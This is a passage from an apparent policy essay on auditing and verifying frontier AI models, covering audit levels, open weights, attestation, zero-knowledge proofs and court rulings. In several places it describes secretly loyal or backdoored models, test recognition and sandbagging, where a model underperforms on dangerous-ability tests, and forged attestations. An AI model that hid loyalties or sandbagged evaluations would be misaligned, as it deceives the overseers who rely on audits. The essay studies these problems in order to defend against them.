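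They propose four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs, so that people know how much an audit can establish.

| Level | Length | What auditors get | Feasible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Black-box access to several versions of a model, including its written reasoning and token probabilities, plus some internal information | Yes, in early pilots |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Grey-box access, samples of training logs, parts of the training data, interviews with staff | Forecast for early to mid-2026, if companies and auditors invested in it |
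| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models, continuous monitoring, authority to look into anything | Not yet |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | A full understanding of the company's systems, hardware and management | Not yet |

They recommend AAL-1 for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as the next goal for the leading companies. They consider METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage report one of the first AAL-1 audits.

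Auditors at the two lowest levels can find honest mistakes but are less likely to detect deliberate deception. They could rule out serious deception by the company only at AAL-4. This large gap matters for detecting secret loyalties, because an executive who had planted one would also be deceiving the auditors. The team that failed to find the hidden objective in Anthropic's game had roughly AAL-1 access.

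The American review period is also too short for any audit above the lowest level. An AAL-2 audit takes months, while the executive order gives the government at most 30 days. A company that hires auditors permanently could let them start during training.

### Should companies publish the weights instead?

If developers published the weights of frontier models, inspectors could examine them without anyone's permission. Many AI researchers oppose publishing the weights because a company cannot undo it. The provider of a closed model can repair a safeguard, block a user or withdraw the model. Once people have downloaded the weights, they can train the safeguards away, and their copies keep working whatever the company does.

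*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) sets out this concern on behalf of more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. It reports many cases of people misusing open-weight models. Filtering dangerous material out of the training data is the safeguard that is hardest to remove after release, but even that may not be enough. The paper estimates that open-weight models are 3 to 12 months behind the most capable closed ones, depending on the ability.

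In April 2026, Anthropic gave only selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview because it judged that the model's hacking ability had advanced sharply. These organisations used the model to find and repair flaws in their own software. Anthropic could restrict access this way only because it had kept the model's weights. In June, it released a model of the same class to everyone, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. Anyone with the released model's weights could have run it without those safeguards.

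However, the restriction only delayed wider access to this level of hacking ability. If the estimated lag of 3 to 12 months for open-weight models holds for hacking, one will match Mythos Preview by April 2027 at the latest.

Supporters of open weights answer that a release should be judged by how much danger it adds to what people can already do with other models, search engines and ordinary hacking tools. In July 2024, nearly two years before Mythos Preview, the US telecommunications agency NTIA found too little evidence to justify restricting open weights and recommended monitoring the risks.

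Their best argument is that open-weight models let outsiders study how well inspection works. Lamerton and Roger built their secretly loyal models from an open-weight model, and AuditBench did the same. Without open-weight models, only the companies' staff and the people they chose could have learned how hard a secret loyalty is to find. Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, count more than 60 peer-reviewed safety studies that used versions of Meta's open-weight model Llama.

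Secrecy also lets a few executives and officials decide who may use the most powerful models and who may inspect them. If one of these people had planted a hidden loyalty in a model, nobody else would have the weights to search for it. Secrecy can fail, too. Thieves have stolen research secrets from at least two frontier developers, according to *Frontier AI Auditing*. If someone stole a model's weights, criminals might get access that honest inspectors lack.

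This reply is convincing for models whose abilities are already widely available. It is much weaker for a model more capable than anything publicly available, because attackers could use the weights immediately, while inspectors would need months to study them. A developer could publish the weights a year or so later, once rivals had caught up and defenders had repaired their software. That would help researchers, but millions of people might already have used the model.

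### Who pays the auditor?

Under the White House accord, each company hires its own auditor. Companies also hire their own financial auditors, and the energy company Enron and the payments company Wirecard both collapsed after theirs failed to stop large frauds. Brundage and colleagues blame such failures on auditors who earn most of their income from a few big clients.

Firms that audit frontier AI have few clients other than its developers. If a firm earns all its income in equal shares from the six companies in the accord, it loses a sixth of that income when one of them leaves. A company that dislikes a finding can also look for a more lenient firm next time.

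Brundage and his colleagues therefore want auditors to disclose their financial ties and use standard contracts, so that companies cannot shop around for lenient terms. They also propose a supervisory body for auditors, like the one the United States set up after the Enron scandal, and want people to soon find other ways to pay for audits. For example, all developers could pay into one fund, and a public body could choose the auditors and pay them from it.

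Even this would not solve the shortage of independent experts, who often move between companies, government and research groups. Two contributors to Singer and colleagues' report on California's law have since joined Anthropic and OpenAI, and a third now works for the state's Office of Emergency Services. The list of contributors discloses all three moves, and nothing suggests that the moves influenced the report. Brundage and colleagues propose waiting periods for people who move between auditing and industry, but long ones could keep away the people who know most about these models.

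### When the government is the inspector

A government institute does not depend on fees from the companies it examines, but its government may have an interest in the result. US officials use frontier models to summarise bills, draft memos and analyse intelligence. *Secret Loyalties in Government AI*, a paper from the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, argues that the executive branch would want to find a model's loyalty to a company or a foreign state but would have no reason to look for a loyalty to itself.

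The same branch can pressure developers in many ways. In 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements worth up to 200 million dollars each with four AI companies. The Commerce Department, which includes CAISI, also decides on export licences for advanced chips, and other officials enforce competition law. The Foundation for American Innovation cites the Biden administration's pressure on social networks to remove posts about the pandemic. Two courts found this probably unconstitutional, but the Supreme Court reversed their decisions without ruling on that question.

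A developer that wants government contracts can guess which answers the government would like its models to give, so officials may not have to ask for them. Inspectors could make this worse, because the developer would learn from their questions what behaviour officials expect.

The think tank wants Congress to create an evaluator outside the executive branch, perhaps within the Government Accountability Office, which answers to Congress. It would test the models officials use and publish its results where possible. Developers might welcome this, because they could tell an official who wanted a hidden loyalty built into a model that inspectors would find it. But inspectors would find it only if they were much better at detecting loyalties than those in the experiments so far.

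The UK institute and the European Commission can also evaluate frontier models, so the Foundation goes too far in claiming that every institution able to do so belongs to the US executive branch. These two have their own interests, and might not look very hard for a model's loyalty to a European government. But inspectors from several governments are unlikely to all want to protect the same person. If each had enough access to find a problem, their agreement could still give some confidence to citizens who trust none of these governments completely.

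### Findings that go out of date

Officials seal a voting machine after testing it, and its program should stay the same until the polls close, but a company may change its chatbot's system prompt, filters or tools several times a month. Brundage and colleagues warn that such changes can make an audit misleading within days or weeks. For example, auditors might test a model that cannot browse the web, and the company might add a browser the following week. The weights and their hash would stay the same, but the model could now read instructions that a stranger has hidden on a website.

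They recommend that auditors state the conditions under which each finding holds and withdraw it when those conditions change. Software could monitor small changes, while a new release or a serious incident would prompt a fresh review. At the end of 2025, most outside assessments still covered only a single point in time.

An inspection before release can also come too late. In July 2026, AI models caused harm outside their developer's systems while they were still being evaluated. Developers also use some models internally for months before releasing them, or never release them. *Frontier AI Auditing* therefore extends audits to internal use, which testing at release would not cover.

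Konrad, Adam and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Open-Box Fallacy* that inspectors should approve a particular use of a model, such as summarising X-rays in one hospital, rather than the model itself, and withdraw the approval if results get worse. Patients let surgeons operate without a theory of how surgeons think because they can rely on exams, supervised practice, liability and the possibility that a surgeon will lose their licence. Similarly, somebody should be able to check an AI system's results, answer for its mistakes, hear complaints and stop it. If any of these safeguards is missing, Konrad and colleagues would not allow the use, however well the model did in tests.

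A model's ability varies a great deal between similar tasks. Konrad and colleagues cite an experiment in which business consultants did better on many tasks with an AI model's help. But on one complex task beyond the model's ability, they were 19 percentage points less likely to reach a correct answer than colleagues without it. Understanding a model's calculations is not always enough either. In a clinical study they cite, researchers could detect a hazard in a model's internal calculations 53 percentage points more often than it appeared in the model's answers.

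Their approach works best where people eventually learn the right answer, as doctors often do. It would do less against a secretly loyal model, because each answer might look reasonable and no patient, customer or voter would have grounds to complain. Nor would it stop someone who downloads an open-weight model to attack computers, since that person will not apply for approval. The approach also depends on follow-up that regulators often neglect. One review of documents for AI medical devices approved in the United States found that only 9 percent included a plan to study performance after approval.

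### Models that recognise a test

The vote-stealing program for the Dutch machines counted votes correctly when too few people had voted for the election to be real. An AI model could learn to behave differently during tests without anyone programming it to, because its training text contains many descriptions of tests.

Konrad and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Needham and colleagues, who asked models whether transcripts of conversations came from tests or real use. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had an AUC of 0.83, which means that, given one random test and one random real conversation, it would rate the test as more likely to be a test 83 percent of the time. Guessing gives 50 percent, and the human comparison group reached 92 percent. Newer models are probably better at this.

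A model that recognises a test may not change its behaviour. But other experiments have shown that developers can train or instruct a model to do badly only on questions about dangerous abilities. Researchers call this sandbagging. Such a model would look harmless to a tester measuring its abilities. Casper and Mindermann report that this kind of behaviour has become a major practical problem for safety testing. They add that developers increasingly use AI models to run the tests, so people may also struggle to check the models doing the testing.

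Testers can make a test harder to recognise by using tasks copied from real work. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, complain that black-box testing, which does not look inside the model, mostly means "effectively asking a machine whether it is safe". Testers with access to a model's intermediate calculations can search them for signs that it has recognised a test or is holding back, and then change them to see whether it behaves differently. The results of such changes need some caution, because in AuditBench a tool that altered the calculations made innocent behaviour look like a fault.

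Deeper access also brings a risk of theft. Tlaie and Farrell would prefer inspectors to work on the developer's premises but considered this unfeasible in 2025. If inspectors connect from elsewhere, a spy could attack their computers instead of the developer's. Tlaie and Farrell recommend protected hardware, confidentiality agreements and official accreditation of evaluators. Each of these precautions reduces the number of people who can take part in the inspection.

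### Small models for public study

Upadhyay and colleagues propose a form of public inspection that doesn't require releasing frontier weights. Any company that deploys a frontier model would also have to publish a smaller version, which they call an "analog model", with 0.5 to 5 percent as many weights. The company would train it on the same data and with the same objectives as the large model, then train it further to imitate the large model's answers.

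The company would publish the small model's weights one to three months after deploying the large one, along with a general description of the training data and the scripts or documents needed to repeat the work. Anyone could then look for faults in the small model and try to apply what they learned to the large one.

The proposal rests on experiments in which a repair developed on one model also worked on another. In one experiment, researchers planted a backdoor in a model with half a billion weights. They then found a list of numbers that switched the backdoor off when they added it to the model's intermediate calculations. A small translation program adapted this list for two larger models with the same kind of backdoor. Before the repair, the backdoors worked almost every time; afterward, they worked less than 5 percent of the time.

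The larger of those two models had three billion weights, about six times as many as the first. A frontier model would have 20 to 200 times as many weights as its analog. Upadhyay and colleagues admit that large models may behave in ways that small ones never do, and that research on whether findings transfer from small models to large ones is at an early stage. For instance, an analog model might be unable to carry out the attacks that made Anthropic restrict Mythos Preview.

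They estimate the cost at 92,759 dollars for a model with eight billion weights, or about 0.1 percent of what it costs to train a frontier model. This looks too low if the company uses the same data. Training the smaller Apertus model, which also has eight billion weights, on 15 trillion tokens would cost a little under two million dollars at the prices assumed earlier. Even that would be only about 2 percent of the frontier budget they assume, so cost is not a serious objection.

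Analog models could be particularly useful for finding planted text. If someone had put a few hundred documents like the ones Souly and colleagues used into a company's training data, the small model would probably learn the backdoor too, and thousands of researchers could search for it. They could not search before the large model's release, because the small model would appear only after the large one was in use.

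The small model would be much less useful for detecting misconduct by the company itself. An executive who wanted the large model to be secretly loyal could have it trained on an extra set of conversations and leave them out of the small model's training. Researchers would then examine a model without the secret loyalty, and they could not tell from the published weights that the company had trained the two differently.

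## Proving which model was tested without publishing it

A system card describes the model that testers examined, but someone who uses a model over the internet cannot tell whether it is the same one. The company may have changed the model since the tests. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) adds that a service that passes questions on to models may secretly use a different one to save money, or an attacker may alter the answer on its way to the user. Publishing the weights would not prove which model is running, because a company could publish one file and run another.

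A proposal from August 2026 combines several tools to prove which model was tested while keeping the model secret. The company would publish a hash of each model it releases, record the safety tests on hardware that can prove which program it ran, and deposit a copy of the model for later release. Until then, zero-knowledge proofs could show that a particular answer came from that model.

Suppose a company releases a model called Heron, and its system card reports that Heron refused 97 of 100 requests for help breaking into computers. Maria, a school secretary with no training in computing, uses Heron at work and wants to know whether this result applies to the model that answers her.

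### A hash for every release

The company hashes Heron's weights, inference code, system prompt and filters, and then hashes the list of hashes to get one fingerprint for the whole system. It puts the first characters of the fingerprint in the model's name, for instance Heron-7c1e, and prints the full fingerprint in the system card.

If the two match, Maria knows that the company claims to be running the tested system. The company has also committed itself to that system, because it cannot later produce a different model with the same hash. But she does not know whether the server loaded those files, because the company's own software displays the name, just as the Nedap machines displayed their own checksums.

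A match also tells her nothing about whether Heron behaves well, since a secretly loyal model has a hash like any other.

Frequent updates make the hash less useful. If an employee corrects a spelling mistake in the system prompt, the combined hash changes as completely as if the company had replaced the weights. Separate hashes let experts see which part changed, but not whether the change matters. After each change, the company would have to repeat the tests or explain why the old results still hold. Maria might see a new hash every week and stop checking it.

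Experts who obtain the files later will want to repeat a recorded question and compare the answers. Chatbots usually choose tokens partly at random, but the company can record the random numbers it used. Rounding is harder to control. Servers process several users' questions together, and the size of the group can change the order in which a chip adds numbers, and so how it rounds the total. If "yes" has a probability of 0.400001 and "no" one of 0.400000, a tiny rounding difference can reverse the choice. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, points out that one changed token then changes every later one. Engineers can fix the order of the additions, as in training, or replace the decimals with whole numbers, which give the same total in any order.

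### Recording the tests on protected hardware

Some chips can produce an attestation, a signed statement of which program they are running. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) explains how an inspector uses one.

1. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip. The chip derives a signing key from them, and the manufacturer publishes a certificate for it.
2. As the machine starts, each layer of software hashes the next one before handing over control.
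3. The chip signs these hashes together with a fresh random number from the inspector, so that nobody can present an old statement as new.
4. The inspector compares the hashes with those of the software they expect, and sends the test questions only if all of them match.

The chip also encrypts everything in the protected part of its memory, called an enclave, to stop the data centre's owner from reading it. The comparison in the last step depends on reproducible builds, which link the hashes to published source code.

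In August 2026 the non-profit AVERI used this method to test Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes the arrangement from Google's side. Google sent the weights into an enclave, AVERI sent unpublished test questions from the industry group MLCommons, and neither could see what the other had sent. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a second test with its own questions. In a 2024 trial, Anthropic and the UK institute had used only public material, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*.

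Both sides also had code they wanted to hide, but hidden code might leak the other side's secrets. *Double Blind Evals* therefore limits hidden code to a list of approved operations that cannot send data anywhere, such as adding two tables of numbers.

The pilot did not fully achieve this. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that AVERI accepted some Google code that could be neither inspected nor restricted to the list. Outsiders cannot reproduce the enclave's operating system because each build needs Google's private signing keys. Google's own services also signed and verified the attestation, so AVERI had to trust the company it was testing. The model fitted on one chip, while the largest models need many, and nobody published a safety score. The protection adds less than 5 percent to the computing work, and most of the expense went into contracts and code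 review.

If Heron went through such a test and the company published the signed record, Maria would know that the system with this hash refused 97 requests. She would have to trust the chip maker and whoever compared the hashes. She would not know how many other versions the company had tried first. MINT Research notes that Meta tested 27 private variants on a public ranking site before releasing Llama 4. The August proposal calls for complete transcripts, so a company could not drop bad answers from a recorded test, but practice runs on an ordinary computer would leave no record. The attestation also covers only the machine used for the test, not the one that answers Maria.

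### Attesting the computers that answer users

The company can use the same method on the computers that serve the public. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues built a prototype that lets users verify that the model they are using passed an audit. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes a Microsoft service that publicly lists the approved versions of the model, the software that runs it and the system prompt.

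Apple has offered a system of this kind to ordinary customers since 2024. When an iPhone cannot handle an AI request on its own, it sends the request to servers called Private Cloud Compute. Apple records the hash of every version of the servers' software in a public log, from which it cannot remove an entry unnoticed, and publishes the software images for researchers to examine. Before sending a request, the phone obtains the servers' attestations and encrypts the request so that only servers running a logged version can read it. To spy on one customer with a special version, Apple would have to list that version in the log, where researchers could find it.

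*A CA Built for the Threat Model We Actually Have*, a blog post about the organisations that certify websites, treats Apple's system as a model for others. Usually a company writes a policy and an auditor samples records to check whether staff followed it, but here the attested program applies the policy itself.

The phone's owner does not have to do anything, but must still trust Apple a good deal, because Apple wrote the phone's software and designed the chips at both ends. The check also serves a narrower purpose than Maria's. Researchers can study the images for ways personal data might leak, but Apple gave them demonstration models for their experiments, and the log does not record whether the answers are accurate or fair.

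Attestation depends on secrets stored inside the chips. Trask and colleagues explain that unless these secrets leak, cheating should require the computers' operator and the chip maker to work together. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix showed that the secrets can leak. Their attack, TEE.fail, used equipment costing less than 1,000 dollars to read signals between a server's processor and its memory, and extracted keys that an attacker could use to forge attestations. The attack requires physical access to the server, which makes it harder for hackers, but an AI company under inspection may own the server, and would then have both the access and a motive to cheat.

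A reader of *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, written under a fellowship at the research institute MIRI, objected on political grounds that manufacturers have used such chips for decades to restrict what people can do with their own devices, and that nothing good can come of building on them. This objection is a reason to care who controls the keys, though it does not make the signatures less reliable.

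If Heron's servers produced attestations and Maria's computer checked them, she would know that the tested system was answering her, unless someone had forged the signatures.

### Depositing the model for later release

So far Maria depends on people who have seen Heron or on chips that have run it. The proposal would eventually let everybody examine the model. The company would deposit an exact copy and commit in advance to releasing it once a condition is met, for example that public models have overtaken Heron in every dangerous ability the company tracks. If open-weight models continue to lag by 3 to 12 months, that could happen within about a year.

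After the release, anyone with enough hardware could hash the files, repeat the recorded tests and look for hidden behaviour. Until then, Maria knows only that a false hash or an invented transcript would probably be discovered. That risk gives the company a reason to be honest now, provided it cannot cancel the release.

The custodian must confirm on the first day that the deposited copy has the published hash, or the company could hand over a harmless model instead. If the company argues that Heron is still too dangerous to release, someone must decide whether the condition for release has been met. The deposit also gives thieves a second place to attack. The company could encrypt the copy and divide the key among five institutions, so that any three could open it together. But three careless or dishonest institutions could then leak the model, and if three lost their parts of the key,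 nobody could open the copy. Basel's election officials had that problem with their USB sticks.

### Proving where an answer came from

A zero-knowledge proof could show Maria, on the day she asks her question, which model answered it, without any special chip. The company first publishes a commitment to the weights, which works like a hash but also lets the company prove statements about the file. With each answer, it sends a proof that the committed weights produced that answer from her question.

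In proof systems, the checker tests random combinations of the results instead of repeating the whole calculation. Suppose part of a model multiplies the input (5, 6) by two rows of weights, (2, 1) and (3, 4).

2 × 5 + 1 × 6 = 16
3 × 5 + 4 × 6 = 39

The checker picks two random numbers, say 7 and 2, and uses them to combine the results, which gives 7 × 16 + 2 × 39 = 190. Combining the rows with the same numbers gives (7 × 2 + 2 × 3, 7 × 1 + 2 × 4) = (20, 15). Multiplying this by the input gives 20 × 5 + 15 × 6 = 190, which matches. If the server had claimed 16 and 40, the first total would have been 192. A server that does not know the random numbers in advance will almost never get a false result past this check.

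For a single input, the check saves no work. But a long text contains thousands of tokens, and the checker has to combine the rows only once. After that, each additional token takes one row of multiplications instead of thousands. Real systems are much more complicated because they must also cover the other steps of the calculation, and some keep the weights hidden from the checker.

Producing the proof takes the most computing resources. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) measured zkLLM, a 2024 system. Anthropic published a newer one, FlashProve, on 2 November 2026, and Pogorelec (2026) reports its computing requirements in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*. The comparison is rough, because the teams used different models and hardware.

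| System | Size of the model | Cost of a proof, compared with running the model | Weights hidden? |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 7 billion weights | 249 to 341 times | Yes |
| Sable | 32 billion weights | 41 to 50 times | No |
| FlashProve | 401 billion weights, about 16 billion of them used for each token | 70 to 95 times | Yes |

This is affordable for an occasional check. Solberg estimates that a Sable proof for 4,096 tokens costs 6.4 cents. But a company that spends $1 million a day on answering questions would need another $70 million to $95 million a day to prove every answer with FlashProve. Constantin (2026) calls the release "intermediate progress" in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*.

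FlashProve also proves less than Maria might expect. According to Solberg, who developed the rival system, its standard setting checks only one token of an answer. Another setting checks every token, but by a looser criterion. If somebody cut off the end of a reply, the rest would still pass as a shorter reply, so a missing warning in the last sentence might go unnoticed. Sable covers the whole reply, including where it stops. But each of its proofs reveals a little about the weights, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 would expose a secret model. FlashProve's commitment also supports only a limited number of proofs. *FlashProve-Next* (2026), a design for commercial services, removes that limit.

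Both systems replace the model with a version that calculates in whole numbers, whose output does not always match the original's. On a standard collection of text, Sable's version of one model chose the same next token as the original in 86.3 percent of places. FlashProve's version disagreed with its original in 6.8 percent of places in one set of texts and 9.4 percent in another. The loss in quality can be small. Sable's versions of two other models scored within two percentage points of the originals on tests of general knowledge and school mathematics. But the proofs cover only the whole-number version, so the company must both test that version and serve it to the public.

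Spot checks are much faster than full proofs. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), the server commits to all its intermediate results, and the checker asks to see those along a few random paths through the network. For a model with seven billion weights, the commitment took 5.8 milliseconds, while a full zkLLM proof took 388 seconds. A single spot check can miss a substituted model, but if each one had a 5 percent chance of exposing it, a hundred would do so with a probability of more than 99 percent. Spot checks therefore suit an auditor who asks many questions better than a user who cares about one answer. The checker also sees the weights along each path, so a company that wants to keep its model secret would have to limit the number of checks.

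With a full proof, Maria would know that the committed model wrote her answer, but not whether the answer is right or how the company trained Heron. Researchers are also working on proofs about training. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) covers models with up to 13 billion weights, but estimates the total time by adding up timings for single operations. Even a proof that the company trained Heron on the declared data would not reveal that someone had planted a few hundred documents in that data.

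### What a refusal shows

Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, made a broad case for such tools in *The importance of full-stack openness and verifiability*, which he published on his own website in 2025. He wants the technology that health, communication and voting depend on to be open source, and verifiable at every level from the application down to the chip. He concedes that this would make it slower and less convenient, and would begin with uses such as voting, where security matters more than performance.

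Buterin's argument concerns what people should build. The 2026 essay *Make Powerful Machines Verifiable* treats refusing a check as "a confession" if the check demonstrably reveals nothing that the company or government has a legitimate reason to hide. It applies this to machines and institutions, which have no right to privacy, but not to individuals.

Its main example is the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. A method existed that let customers check that an exchange had counted their balances, without showing them anyone else's. FTX did not adopt it, and the company's collapse in 2022 revealed that it had spent billions of dollars of its customers' money.

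But this example was chosen with hindsight. A refusal is stronger evidence when honest companies rarely refuse. Suppose one company in five is hiding something and 90 percent of those refuse a check. If only 5 percent of the honest companies refuse, the probability that a company is hiding something rises from 20 to 82 percent after a refusal. If 60 percent of them refuse because the check is expensive or new, it rises only to 27 percent.

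Honest AI companies still have good reasons to refuse the stronger checks. One reader of the essay doubted that zero-knowledge proofs could handle the amounts of data in its AI examples, and called account balances "easy mode". Another pointed out that cautious organisations see any outside access as a risk, and that the people proposing a check often have to show that the risk is small. The essay concedes that proving a check harmless can be difficult, and regards a refusal even to help develop such checks as a warning sign. That is more reasonable than treating every refusal as an admission of guilt, because proofs currently take so much computation that an honest company might decline to prove its answers. Publishing a hash takes almost no effort and reveals very little, so refusing to do that would be harder to explain.

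### Can someone without special knowledge check a proof?

*Publicly Understandable Electronic Voting* (Gat, 2026) argues that the German judgment effectively disqualifies voting systems that rely on complex cryptography such as zero-knowledge proofs, because voters cannot verify such a proof without running a program to do it. This argument goes further than the judgment, which left open whether technical means other than a paper record could be enough. But it fits the Court's view that a confirmation on a screen is not enough.

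Gat therefore proposes a stricter test, under which people must be able to verify an election even if all the software they use for it is malicious. In Gat's voting system, a transparent lottery machine in the booth draws a number, say 48213. When the voter chooses candidate B, the voting machine marks a paper ballot and prints a receipt with a number beside each candidate. The voter's number is beside B, and the others come from earlier voters, so a stranger who finds the receipt cannot tell whom the voter chose. The voter puts the ballot in a box and can later look for 48213 under B in a published list. The authorities also print the list in sections of about 5,000 votes, which people can count by hand.

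Gat carries some risk to secrecy in return, because officials who recorded the numbers and saw a receipt could work out the vote. Many voters would also not follow the mathematics of its risk-limiting audit of the paper ballots. Still, it shows how much a design can let voters check when the facts to verify are a mark on paper and a sum.

People can't practically check an AI model's answer by hand. The model in the FlashProve experiment uses about 16 billion weights for a single token, so a person doing one multiplication a second, day and night, would need about 500 years to check that token. Maria can compare two hashes by eye, but she needs software to compute them and an expert to explain why a match matters.

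She could instead choose whose software to trust. Because the rules for checking a proof are public, a university, a newspaper and a consumer group could each write a program that applies them, and Maria could use whichever she liked. Trask and colleagues recommend a similar approach for attested software. Users can rebuild it themselves or leave this to somebody they trust, and one honest person who publishes a mismatch is enough to expose a false version. This would be a large improvement on Germany in 2005, when voters had to rely on one state institute whose reports stayed secret.

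It would probably still fall short of what the German Court requires for elections. The judges wanted citizens to be able to follow the essential steps themselves, and did not suggest that being able to choose among experts would be enough. The difference matters most when the experts disagree. If nine programs accept a proof and one rejects it, Maria cannot tell which is right, whereas people who disagree about a paper ballot can look at it together.

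All ten programs may also agree on a wrong answer. If someone has forged an attestation with a stolen key, every program that trusts the chip maker's certificate will accept it. In the 2019 Swiss system, the false shuffle proofs satisfied the published rules, so a second checking program would have accepted them too, even if the expert voters trusted most had written it.

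## What courts require of opaque software outside elections

Since the 2009 judgment, German judges and the EU Court of Justice have ruled on speed cameras, police databases, passenger screening and credit scores, where the people affected could not examine the software either. The courts required much less than letting the public examine the software, and mostly gave access only to the person affected or to an official.

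### Why the 2009 requirement is about elections

The 2009 requirement is based on the special place of elections in the Basic Law. In an election, the people hand state power to their representatives, and parliament's later control of the government depends on that step. If the count is false, the politicians who should investigate it may hold their seats because of it.

A company that releases a chatbot does not transfer state power. Even if millions of people ask the chatbot which party to support, each still casts their own vote, as they would after reading a newspaper. The fundamental rights in the Basic Law also bind the state directly, but private companies only indirectly, mainly through how courts interpret ordinary law.

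The Court has imposed more duties on some powerful private organisations. In 2018 it ruled on the case of a football fan whom organisers had banned from stadiums across Germany. It held that an organiser who controls access to an important part of social life needs a factual reason to exclude someone, and must normally hear that person and explain the decision on request. A dominant AI company might owe its users the same if it closed their accounts. But this would only help users learn why they were excluded, and would not give the public a right to examine the model. Parliament could create such a right, but the 2009 judgment does not oblige it to.

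### When a public authority relies on a model

The argument for extending the requirement is stronger when public authorities use AI to make decisions or advise the officials who make them. Suppose an immigration office has a language model read applications for residence permits and recommend which to refuse, and busy officials follow the recommendation in 98 of 100 cases. Voters control the office indirectly, because its officials answer to a minister, who answers to an elected parliament. If nobody in the office can say why the model recommended a refusal, the minister cannot explain the refusal to parliament.

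The 2009 judges also relied on the rule of law, which requires all state power, not only elections, to be open to control. A hidden fault in a model shared by hundreds of offices could also spread as widely as one in a shared voting program.

An applicant, however, receives a letter and can ask for reasons, whereas the secret ballot prevents voters from learning what happened to their own vote. The applicant can also sue, since Article 19 of the Basic Law guarantees access to the courts against acts of public authority. A judge can then go through the documents without using the model, and this review serves a similar purpose to a recount.

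German law also limits decisions that no human makes. The Administrative Procedure Act allows fully automatic decisions only if another legal provision permits them and the authority has no discretion. This rule would not cover the immigration office in the example, because an official signs each letter. The EU Court of Justice dealt with a similar gap in a 2023 case about the German credit bureau Schufa. It held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision under EU data protection law if a lender relies heavily on the score.

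Lawsuits work badly when nobody notices the fault. If the model recommended refusal slightly more often for applicants from one country, only someone who compared thousands of cases would see the pattern. Lawsuits also do not help people who never learn that software has examined them. Both problems are good reasons for more control than the courts can provide, but an independent office with access to all the cases could probably find such a pattern more easily than individual citizens.

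### Speed cameras: access to data that exist

The Federal Constitutional Court accepted a kind of official approval for speed cameras that it had found insufficient for voting machines. The PTB, the institute that tested Nedap's sample machine, also tests speed cameras. If it has approved the design and the police use the camera as instructed, German courts normally treat the reading as reliable after deducting a tolerance. Judges must examine the technology only if there are concrete signs of an error. The Court considers this acceptable because authorities handle huge numbers of traffic offences and a fine is less serious than a criminal penalty.

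But drivers often need data to find signs of an error, and the authority may have data that is not in the case file. In November 2020 a chamber of the Court ruled in favour of a driver whom the authorities had refused such material. Fromm (2021), in *Scope of the right of access to the files*, reports that the chamber set aside both lower rulings and sent the case back. The judges relied on the right to a fair trial, which includes "equality of arms" between the authority and the accused. Drivers may see information the authority holds outside the file if they name it specifically, it concerns the alleged offence and it is recognisably relevant to their defence. They can then give it to their own expert.

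Lawyers and engineers still dispute which data this covers. In a 2022 ruling, a local court read the decision as making the release of the whole measurement series indispensable (Gesetze Bayern, 2022). The PTB argues that the whole series cannot help anyone check a single reading, even if the camera cancelled many other readings (*Der Erkenntniswert von Statistikdatei, gesamter Messreihe und Annullationsrate in der amtlichen Geschwindigkeitsüberwachung*, roughly "What statistics files, whole measurement series and cancellation rates reveal in official speed checks"). In January 2023 the state constitutional court, the Verfassungsgerichtshof Baden-Württemberg, nevertheless found that the trial of a driver accused of going 44 km/h too fast had been unfair because he could not get measurement data.

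Some speed cameras keep no raw data. The Federal Constitutional Court (Bundesverfassungsgericht, 2023) considered one of them in an order of June 2023. A driver had been fined 105 euros for driving 22 km/h over the limit, on the evidence of a Leivtec XV3 camera. He said that the camera's older software had stored many individual measurements until an update ended this, and he argued that the police should use only devices that keep the raw data. His lawyer added that later tests had found errors in this type of camera, and that experts could have noticed them sooner from raw data.

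The Court did not accept the complaint for decision. The 2020 ruling gave drivers access to existing information, but this driver wanted the state to create evidence, and he had not shown that the constitution requires it to. The judges did not rule out such a duty. Saarland's constitutional court had recognised one in 2019, at least where a driver has no other reliable means of defence and the device could store useful data. Most higher courts disagree. Drivers still cite the Saarland ruling, as one did in a 2025 case before North Rhine-Westphalia's constitutional court, and argue that people must in principle be able to check an accusation that rests on an algorithm.

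If the immigration office does not record which version of the AI model it used and what instructions the model received, a right to existing data will not help a rejected applicant find out what went wrong.

### Passenger screening: criteria fixed in advance

Under EU law, airlines send passengers' booking data to national police units, which check it against databases and against criteria for spotting possible terrorists and serious criminals. A Belgian human rights group, the Ligue des droits humains, challenged Belgium's version of the system. In June 2022, the EU Court of Justice upheld the EU directive behind it but interpreted the directive narrowly (case C-817/19).

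The directive requires "pre-determined" criteria. The judges concluded that the police may not use self-learning systems that can change the criteria, or how much each one counts, without human intervention or review. They also objected to the opacity of such systems. If nobody can find out why a program picked a passenger, an official cannot properly review the match and the passenger may be unable to challenge it in court. These reviews are essential because in 2018 and 2019 they showed that at least five out of six people the software picked out were false matches. *Machine learning and profiling in the PNR system* (Gerards, 2023) raises the concern that automated processing can also affect some groups more than others.

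It is unclear how much machine learning the ruling excludes. Many models, including most language models, do not change their own weights during use, so an authority could train a model, freeze it and claim that its criteria are fixed in advance. That might answer the first objection but not the second, because a frozen model can be just as hard to understand as one that keeps learning. The second objection therefore seems more important for today's AI.

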